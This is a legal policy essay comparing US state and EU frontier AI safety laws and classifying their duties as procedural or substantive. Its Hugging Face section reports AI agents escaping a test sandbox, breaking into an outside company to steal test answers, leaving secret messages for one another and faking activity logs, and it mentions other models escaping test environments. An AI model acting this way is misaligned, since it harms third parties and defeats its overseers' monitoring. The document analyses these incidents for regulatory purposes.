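# Procedural and Substantive Safety Duties for AI Developers

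## What the frontier AI laws require

Frontier AI laws put safety duties on the companies that train AI models with the most computing power. California, New York and Illinois had enacted such laws by October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act. Most of the duties are steps a developer must take, such as writing a safety plan, assessing a model's risks, publishing the results and reporting accidents to a public body.

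California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it releases a new model. But the act sets no level of risk at which the developer must hold the model back, according to the archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act could stop a release only through the developer's own published safety plan, which the developer must follow.

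### Developers, risks and incidents

The three state laws are SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315. They share their central definitions almost word for word. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or has started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and the count includes the first run and later rounds of training.

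A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these duties.

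The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes this flexibility in its guide comparing the four regimes, last updated in July 2026.

In the state laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about by one of these routes:

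- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, and risks from the federal government's lawful activities. EU law uses the term "systemic risk". The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, covers four such risks, namely weapons of the kinds just listed, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation, which is not on the American list.

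A safety framework (the state laws call it a "frontier AI framework") is the document in which a large developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must address ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the mitigations it then applies, and its review of those mitigations before release or extensive internal use. The subjects also include the developer's use of outside assessors and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The developer chooses the thresholds and the mitigations. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. New York requires the developer to describe all this "in detail", a phrase that the California and Illinois laws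 omit.

The Code of Practice requires a similar framework, which must also explain how the developer decides whether a systemic risk is acceptable.

Critical safety incidents are the events that frontier developers must report under the state laws. The statutes list four:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
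- a developer loses control of a model, and the loss causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

Deception is the only item on the list that a developer must report even if nobody has been harmed yet. It is reportable only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

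### The four regimes compared

California became the first state with a frontier AI law when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, having vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois became the third state with such a law, and the first to mandate independent audits, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Only California's law was in effect by December 2026, since the other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

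In Europe, the AI Act is binding, but the Code of Practice is optional. METR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California | Developers of models above 10^25 operations deployed in the EU; the AI Office can make exceptions in both directions |
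| What they must publish | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California, plus a summary of the yearly audit and a redacted audit report | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| What they must report to the authorities | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments for internal use, by default every three months | As in California, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts | As in New York, plus the redacted audit report | Serious incidents; under the Code, also the framework, and a model report before release |
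| How fast they must report incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under the Code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
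| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; the new office for disclosure statements | Attorney general; the agency for disclosure statements | European AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Under Article 101 of the Act, 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
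| Can injured people sue under it? | The act gives them no such right; employees can sue over retaliation | No; the act expressly creates no private right of action | No; the act expressly creates no private right of action | The Act gives them no claim for damages |
| Dates of effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
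| Source | AGORA | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly | METR, except for the last word on fines and lawsuits, which is the Act's |

The main state penalties apply when a large developer does not publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, does not report an incident, or does not comply with its own framework. Illinois also penalizes failure to have an audit done. None of these penalties covers the release of a dangerous model unless the release violates the developer's framework.

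New York and Illinois set one condition for developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, which is that a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must identify the company, its addresses, its major owners and its contact persons. A developer without one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Large developers must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

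### Reporting, disclosure, audits and whistleblowers

All four regimes require developers to report to a public authority. In the states, an incident report can be brief: the date, why the event qualifies, and what the statutes call "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Members of the public can also file reports, but the authorities are required to review only those from developers. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice must report more to the AI Office: a root-cause analysis, a description of the chain of events, and the corrective measures taken or recommended. They must also send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

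California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments from their public-records laws, though officials may share incident reports with other parts of government. Each year, state authorities must produce an anonymised, aggregated account of the incidents they have reviewed. The first accounts are due from January 1, 2027 in California, from January 1, 2028 in New York and by January 1, 2029 in Illinois.

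The American laws require more public disclosure than the European rules. Every frontier developer in the three states must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include this information in the "system card", the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a model. Illinois also requires the summaries to be in machine-readable form.

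Developers may redact passages when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must then describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The ban on misleading statements does not cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

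Under the Code of Practice, a developer must submit a report to the AI Office before it puts a model on the EU market. The report describes the model, documents how the developer analysed and mitigated systemic risks, and justifies accepting the remaining risks. The public gets only a summary, and only if and to the extent that publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

Illinois is the only state that requires an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports. METR calls this a "procedural compliance audit" because the auditor does not have to judge whether the models are safe. California and New York require a developer to describe in its framework its approach to using outside assessors, but do not require it to hire any.

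The Code of Practice asks signatories to have independent evaluators examine the models themselves, though it has no equivalent of the Illinois audit. Signatories should do this for each new frontier model, and at least every six months afterwards for their most capable ones, unless the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before its release.

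California and Illinois protect whistleblowers in their frontier laws. Both laws cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or a responsible superior. The laws also prohibit contracts that would prevent such reports and require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for them. New York's amended RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, although METR's overview lists the state's obligations as the same as California's apart from the more detailed framework and faster incident reports. In Europe the protection comes mainly from the EU Whistleblowing Directive, which covers employees whose contracts fall under EU law. Signatories of the Code also commit to telling their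 workers every year about their whistleblower policy.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI statute at the start of December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The main federal attempts to override state AI laws had been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier developers, was pending. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to override only state laws less stringent than the bill, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

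## What makes a safety duty procedural or substantive

A procedural duty requires a developer to take a step, such as publishing a report or letting an auditor in. A substantive duty requires the developer to reach or maintain a level of safety that someone else sets, or not to do something dangerous. A provision creates a procedural duty if a developer could comply with it fully and still impose any level of risk on other people.

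A substantive safety duty can still permit some risk, as every safety law does. A driver who keeps to a limit of 50 kilometres an hour can still kill a pedestrian, but she cannot lawfully pass a school at 150. If the law only required her to log her speeds, she could lawfully drive at 150 as long as she recorded it. The speed limit is substantive and the logging requirement is procedural, even if keeping the log makes her slow down. How much a duty changes behaviour is a separate, empirical question.

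Some duties fall between procedural and substantive. One kind is a self-set duty, a legal duty to follow a safety standard that the developer wrote and may change. The three state laws, for example, require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A framework may forbid a release on a given day, but the developer can change the limit, so over time the duty permits whatever risk the developer is willing to write into the framework.

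A statute's headings and findings are poor guides to which kind of duty it contains. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 placed its ban on releasing dangerous models in a section titled "Transparency requirements", according to the copy in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, begins with findings, including that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". Findings are not binding, and no later section requires due care.

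### Environmental review

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 is a clear example of procedural law. It requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment, but it does not limit those effects.

The leading case is *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The US Forest Service had studied a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State and decided to grant a permit. Opponents sued, partly because the study contained no finished plan for protecting the local mule deer. The Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act required no such plan. The act prohibits only "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", Justice John Paul Stevens wrote. The Forest Service had to discuss possible mitigation, but it could then lawfully approve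 the resort even if the project led to the loss of 15 percent, 50 percent or all of the herd.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board had produced a study of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court threw out its approval of the railway, ruling that the Board had not properly examined the extra drilling and refining the line might bring. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the National Environmental Policy Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and told judges to defer to agencies' reasonable choices about how far a study should reach. Under the act, then, an agency may accept any harm it has studied, and it has a good deal of latitude over what to study.

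The Endangered Species Act, by contrast, forbids federal agencies to take actions likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to save a small fish, the snail darter. More study could not have made the dam lawful, so Congress had to exempt it from the Act the following year.

### Who holds the right

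People with a sufficient stake can sue a federal agency for skipping a step in environmental review, so outsiders can sometimes enforce a purely procedural duty. The frontier AI laws give outsiders no such role. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld supplied the standard vocabulary for describing this difference.

In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), Hohfeld argued that a right, in the strict sense, is always paired with a duty. If a landowner has a right that her neighbour stay off her land, the neighbour has a duty to her to stay off. The right and the duty are the same relation, described from each party's position. So for any legal duty, one can look for whoever holds the matching right.

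If a large developer fails to publish the framework that New York's act requires, the state holds the claim against it. The attorney general can sue for a penalty, but injured people have no private right of action. Suppose a hospital in Albany shuts down after a cyberattack, and the developer of the model used in the attack had broken the act. The patients could not sue under the act, but they may have claims in negligence or nuisance, which the act leaves intact.

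Hohfeld also separated rights from powers, such as the power to bring a lawsuit. A legislature could make developers owe a duty to each resident and still let only the attorney general enforce it, though a right is worth less to a holder who cannot enforce it. Nothing in the wording of the New York act suggests such an arrangement.

Making a duty substantive does not give private parties a right to sue. The RAISE Act as passed contained a release ban but ruled out private lawsuits. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have let the attorney general seek damages as well as penalties but gave injured members of the public no claim. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* warns that SB 53 creates a bottleneck by relying on one attorney general's office with hundreds of other priorities, which would also have been true of SB 1047.

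### Three other distinctions

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance exactly what someone must do, from standards, which state an aim and leave the details to later judgement. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, treat the two (they call standards "principles") as ends of a spectrum. One of their examples of a principle is that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure. One of their examples of a rule is that developers must evaluate models for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. In that pair the vague provision is substantive and the precise one is procedural, but all four combinations are possible:

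| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedural** | Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | Describe "in detail" how you apply mitigations |
| **Substantive** | Do not release a model that scores above a fixed mark on a named test | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |

Both procedural examples come from New York's amended act. The example of a substantive standard comes from SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, and the example of a substantive rule is hypothetical. Stanford Law School describes SB 1047 as a ban on models that failed "defined safety tests", which would make it a substantive rule, but the bill defined no tests. Developers had to write their own testing procedures, and the ban depended on whether the risk was unreasonable.

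Schuett and colleagues point out that rules are easier to enforce than principles but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting with principles, under close oversight, because the risks are poorly understood and safety practices are still new.

Both procedural and substantive duties can apply before or after harm. Procedural duties include publishing a risk assessment before any harm and reporting an incident, often afterward. Substantive duties include a release ban, which applies before harm, and liability for damages, which applies after it. SB 1047 provided for action at both times. The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, or recover a penalty for a violation that had hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety.

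The third distinction is the easiest to mistake for the divide between procedural and substantive duties. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer divided a firm's work into planning, acting and output, and classified regulation by the stage it targets. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or methods, such as a guard on a saw. Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a maximum level of dust in a workshop, and leaves the method to the firm. Management-based regulation requires firms to study their own hazards and plan for them. Food-safety rules, for example, require processors to identify and control the points where contamination could enter.

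The laws on safety frameworks are management-based. Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach most useful where firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and where regulators cannot easily measure the result. Catastrophic risk is clearly hard to measure. It is less clear that frontier developers differ that much, since *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten of them in the United States. Ball and Ramakrishnan still favour regulating a developer's procedures and activities over the properties of single models, because some risks, such as sabotage by an insider, have little to do with any one model.

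Most management-based duties are procedural, but the categories do not match exactly. A law may require a firm only to make a plan, or it may also require the firm to carry out the plan, which makes the duty self-set. If a regulator must approve the plan against its own benchmark, the duty becomes substantive. Technology-based duties can also be hard to classify. SB 1047 required that, before training a model, developers be able to shut it down promptly. This limits the hazard of a model running out of control on the developer's own machines, but does nothing about what customers do with the model in ordinary use. The test gives a clear answer here only once the risk is specified.

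### Five grades of duty

The provisions that legislators have written for frontier AI run from weak to strong:

| Grade | What the developer must do | Where the duty appears | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a summary of its risk assessment | SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Procedural |
| 2 | Carry out an assessment | SB 1047 (vetoed), EU AI Act | Procedural |
| 3 | Follow its own framework | SB 53, the amended RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Self-set |
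| 4 | Take reasonable care to prevent severe harm | SB 1047 (vetoed); the RAISE Act as passed had a similar duty (repealed) | Substantive |
| 5 | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | SB 1047 (vetoed), the RAISE Act as passed (repealed) | Substantive |

A duty to publish an assessment differs from a duty to carry one out. New York's amended act requires summaries of the assessments that a developer conducts under its own framework, so a developer with a thin framework can lawfully publish a thin summary. SB 1047 required the assessment itself, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Before release, a developer had to assess whether its model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused in certain ways, or something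 comparably grave. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

SB 1047 also set a minimum standard for the third grade. It would have required developers to implement their safety protocols as written, and to specify protections in them that, if they worked, would satisfy the duty of reasonable care. A weak protocol would therefore have been a violation in itself. New York's amended act sets no such minimum.

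Reasonable care is the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that SB 1047's duties of care may only have codified and sharpened duties that developers already had under general law. The bill listed four considerations, none of them conclusive, for judging whether a developer had met these duties: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks. Because of the comparison with other developers, the standard would have risen if safety practice across the industry improved, and perhaps fallen if every company became less careful.

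A release ban is stricter than a duty of care because it concerns the risk that remains after the developer has taken every reasonable precaution. If that risk is still unreasonable, the developer has satisfied the duty of care but cannot release the model. SB 1047's ban also covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

Newsom's veto did not clearly reject these duties. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wrote that it ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He complained of "stringent standards" for even basic functions, which may have been aimed at the duty of care or the ban, but he named neither. SB 53,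 which he signed a year later, contains neither a general duty of care nor a release ban, but it keeps the size threshold he had criticised. His criticism of the threshold had some merit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

New York briefly went further than California. The text Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025 required "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and prohibited deployment if such a risk would remain. The attorney general could seek an injunction, or penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But Hochul had negotiated a replacement with lawmakers, which she signed on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)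 confirms that the release ban is gone. The December text was due to take effect 90 days after signing, on March 19, so on paper the ban may have been law for about a week.

The replacement also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth and left out the provision on injunctions. It was stricter in other ways. It lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as catastrophic from 100 or more to more than 50, and it requires developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of the risk from using their models internally. The ban was reduced to a requirement that developers describe, as one of the ten subjects of their framework, how they review their assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy.

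Critics had attacked the original text as too vague. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law, argued in the Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* that the act gave no criteria for an appropriate safeguard and held developers responsible for misuse they could not foresee. The first complaint is fair, and A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* likewise observes that the act left the meaning of "unreasonable risk" open for later regulation or litigation. The second overlooks the act's definition of critical harm, which included harm by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. More detail can also reduce vagueness. SB 1047, for example, would have had a state agency issue yearly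 guidance on preventing unreasonable risks.

The European duty is harder to classify. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but does not say how far they must reduce them. The Code of Practice adds a risk-acceptance step. A signatory defines measurable tiers of risk, explains which it considers acceptable and why, and may go ahead with a model only if the risks fall within those it accepts. Because the developer decides which risks are acceptable, this works more like a self-set duty of the third grade than the fifth-grade release ban it resembles.

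Under Article 93 of the Act, however, the European Commission can require mitigation where an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and it can restrict or recall a model. If it uses these powers, the Commission rather than the developer will in effect set the limit, and the European duty will become substantive.

### One release under all five duties

Suppose a large developer has finished a new model. In the company's own tests, the model broke into simulated networks like those of an electricity company, with almost no human help. The company's testers took two days to get around the filters meant to block requests for such attacks. The developer wants to release the model next week.

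A developer whose only duty is to publish an assessment can release a dangerous model. It complies by posting a summary of the tests and their results on the day of release, perhaps with technical details redacted for cybersecurity, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about the danger.

A duty to carry out an assessment changes little in this case, because the developer has already run tests. The developer might need a few more days to examine modified copies of the model or write up its methods. The duty would matter more to a developer that had preferred not to test. The recorded results may also become evidence in a later negligence case.

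Under the third grade, what the developer must do depends on its framework. If the framework requires a model with this capability to have filters that withstand a month of attack, the developer has to delay the release, improve the filters or change the framework. The New York act allows 30 days to publish a changed framework and the justification for it. Read literally, this would let the developer relax the requirement, release the model the next day and publish the change and its justification weeks later, though it would risk making a misleading statement if the old version stayed on its website. If the framework promises only "appropriate" safeguards, the developer may not need to change it before releasing the model. There are already disputes over whether developers have followed their frameworks.

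Under a duty of reasonable care, the weak filters become the main problem. A court applying SB 1047's list would consider how thoroughly the developer had investigated the failure and what its competitors did with similar models. A general release next week would look careless if competitors had first released such models only to vetted security teams. If they had all released theirs with comparable filters, the developer would have a better defence, though not a complete one. It could probably meet the duty by fixing the known weakness and limiting early access, even if some danger remained.

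Under a release ban, the developer must decide whether the remaining danger is unreasonable. Under SB 1047's test, the developer must hold the model back if there is an unreasonable risk that it will cause or materially enable an attack on critical infrastructure with mass casualties or $500 million in damage. This applies however careful the developer has been and whatever its competitors have done. A model likely to cause many smaller thefts would probably not trigger the ban.

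Even then, the developer first decides whether to release the model, because neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act required a licence or official approval before release. SB 1047 gave the developer until 30 days after the model first went into use to submit a signed statement of compliance, which included an assessment of possible critical harms. To stop an upcoming release, an attorney general would have had to learn of the test results some other way, such as from an employee.

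## Interests that the safety statutes do not name

California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois can leave people's interests unnamed in three ways. The harm may be of a kind the statute does not list, or of a listed kind but too small to count. Or it may fit the definition completely, but the people who suffer it cannot enforce the statute.

If a model breaks into a company's computers, the company may suffer a harm that SB 53 does not list. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers death, serious injury, and damage to or loss of property. Because AGORA's copy of the act defines property as "tangible or intangible", a model that wiped the company's databases would cause a listed kind of harm. A model that only read and copied confidential files arguably would not, since the company would still have the files. The clean-up cost might count as a loss of property,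 but it would have to exceed $1 billion to meet the definition.

The threshold excludes harm to small numbers of people. Suppose a terrorist makes a nerve agent with a model's expert help and kills 40 people. Chemical weapons are on the list, but the developer would not have to report the attack because the harm must reach more than 50 people. It would have to report even one injury if the cause was a loss of control over the model or a theft of its weights. The harm must also arise from a single incident. If a model extorted $200,000 from each of 10,000 small businesses, the total would be $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 10,000 separate incidents.

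People abroad and people not yet born can fall within SB 53's definition but cannot enforce the act. The definition counts "people" regardless of where they live or when they are born, so sixty deaths in Jakarta would count as much as sixty in Fresno. Deaths in twenty years from a risk that a developer takes today would count equally, if the risk was foreseeable. Only California's attorney general, however, can sue for the act's penalties. Residents of Fresno cannot sue for them either, though they can vote for the attorney general, which residents of Jakarta and future people cannot do.

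### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour and confined the models to an isolated computing environment. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a way onto the internet, worked out that the company Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

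Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. About 700 agents (programs in which a model uses software tools with little human direction) took part over roughly two and a half days, according to a state complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI found that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services.

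Jonathan Snow told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Snow is a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. The act defines a critical safety incident in four ways, and an event needs to meet only one of them.

The first limb covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results. The agents were seeking test answers, and nobody was physically hurt. The act's whistleblower chapter has a broader version that also covers damage to or loss of property. That version helps determine which employees the act protects, but it does not widen the duty to report.

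The second limb requires a catastrophic risk to materialise and cause harm. The incident involved two kinds of conduct that count, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far too small to qualify, with no deaths or injuries and no sign of losses close to $1 billion.

The third limb applies when a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is physically injured as a result. OpenAI had plainly lost control in the ordinary sense, but the limb also requires a death or physical injury.

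That leaves deception aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* soon after the incident and found each uncertain.

They were unsure whether the agents had been deceptive, because public accounts did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task. In late August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their investigation. According to Mission Local, they found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like an attempt to deceive monitors. Snow had given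 the state's view more than two weeks before these findings became public.

The exception for tests probably does not help OpenAI. It appears only in the fourth limb and covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exception when it claims that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

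Arnold and Llerena thought the fourth condition the hardest to satisfy, because an incident with no injuries and limited financial damage is far from mass harm. A reasonable counterargument is that the condition concerns what an incident demonstrates about risk, not how much damage it did. Hundreds of agents had broken into a real company against their developer's wishes, and OpenAI had missed several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The state was clearly right about the first three conditions. Its view of the fourth was defensible on August 10 but has been harder to defend since.

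The wording also creates a practical problem. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials need information from the developer to judge whether an incident involved deception or revealed a greater risk, but the developer has to send that information only if the incident did either.

Even a mandatory report would have done little to help Hugging Face. OpenAI would have had 15 days to send a short statement to a state office, which could have kept the statement confidential. SB 53 does not require a developer to notify a company attacked by its model.

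State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. He may well be right, because SB 1047's reporting duty extended to models acting on their own without a user's request and to critical failures of a developer's controls, even if no one was hurt. But the incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, so the break-in would have mattered as a warning of something worse rather than as a wrong to Hugging Face.

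OpenAI has since proposed an amendment to SB 53 that comes closer to naming Hugging Face's interest. It would require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Governor Newsom asked state agencies in September to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Either change could bring a similar break-in to the state's attention, but neither would by itself give the victim a claim.

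Outsiders besides Hugging Face were affected in 2026. Engadget reports that Anthropic's Claude models broke out of their testing environments and got into three outside organisations. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and adds that SB 53 did not cover this or the incidents at Anthropic and Meta. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

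The total is uncertain. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during tests, but had made only 27 of them public. IBTimes UK cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

### Could an outsider sue?

Suppose OpenAI had skipped a step that the law required, such as publishing a risk assessment, and Hugging Face wanted to sue over it. Hugging Face would first need standing. In US federal courts, this means a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it.

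The leading case, *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), concerned a procedural duty. Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult wildlife officials about projects that could jeopardise a listed species. The government had decided that the duty did not apply to projects abroad, and conservation groups sued. One member had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in Egypt, another had visited the habitat of elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka, and both intended to return some day. The Supreme Court held that "some day" was too vague to make an injury imminent. The act allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court held that Congress could not give everyone standing merely to make the government follow its own procedures.

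In footnote 7 of the opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the law relaxes the usual requirements of immediacy and remedy for people suing over a procedure that protects their concrete interests. He gave the example of someone who lives next to the site of a proposed dam. If the licensing agency fails to prepare an environmental study, the neighbour can sue because the procedure protects her home, even though she cannot prove that a study would change the decision and the dam may be years from completion. Someone who lives at the other end of the country has no such interest and cannot sue.

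After the break-in, Hugging Face looks much like the dam's neighbour. If a statute gave it a right to have OpenAI assess the risks of OpenAI's tests, Hugging Face would not have to prove that an assessment would have prevented the attack. But footnote 7 applies only to people who already have a legal procedural right, and the frontier AI laws give Hugging Face none. A member of the public who only fears the next attack is more like the person across the country, and would probably lose even if a statute allowed her to sue.

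An outsider might instead claim an informational injury, which is the harm of being denied information that the law requires someone to disclose. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organization, to disclose its donors and spending as a political committee. The Supreme Court held that the voters had standing because, on their reading of the statute, they were entitled to the information, and it would have helped them evaluate candidates for office.

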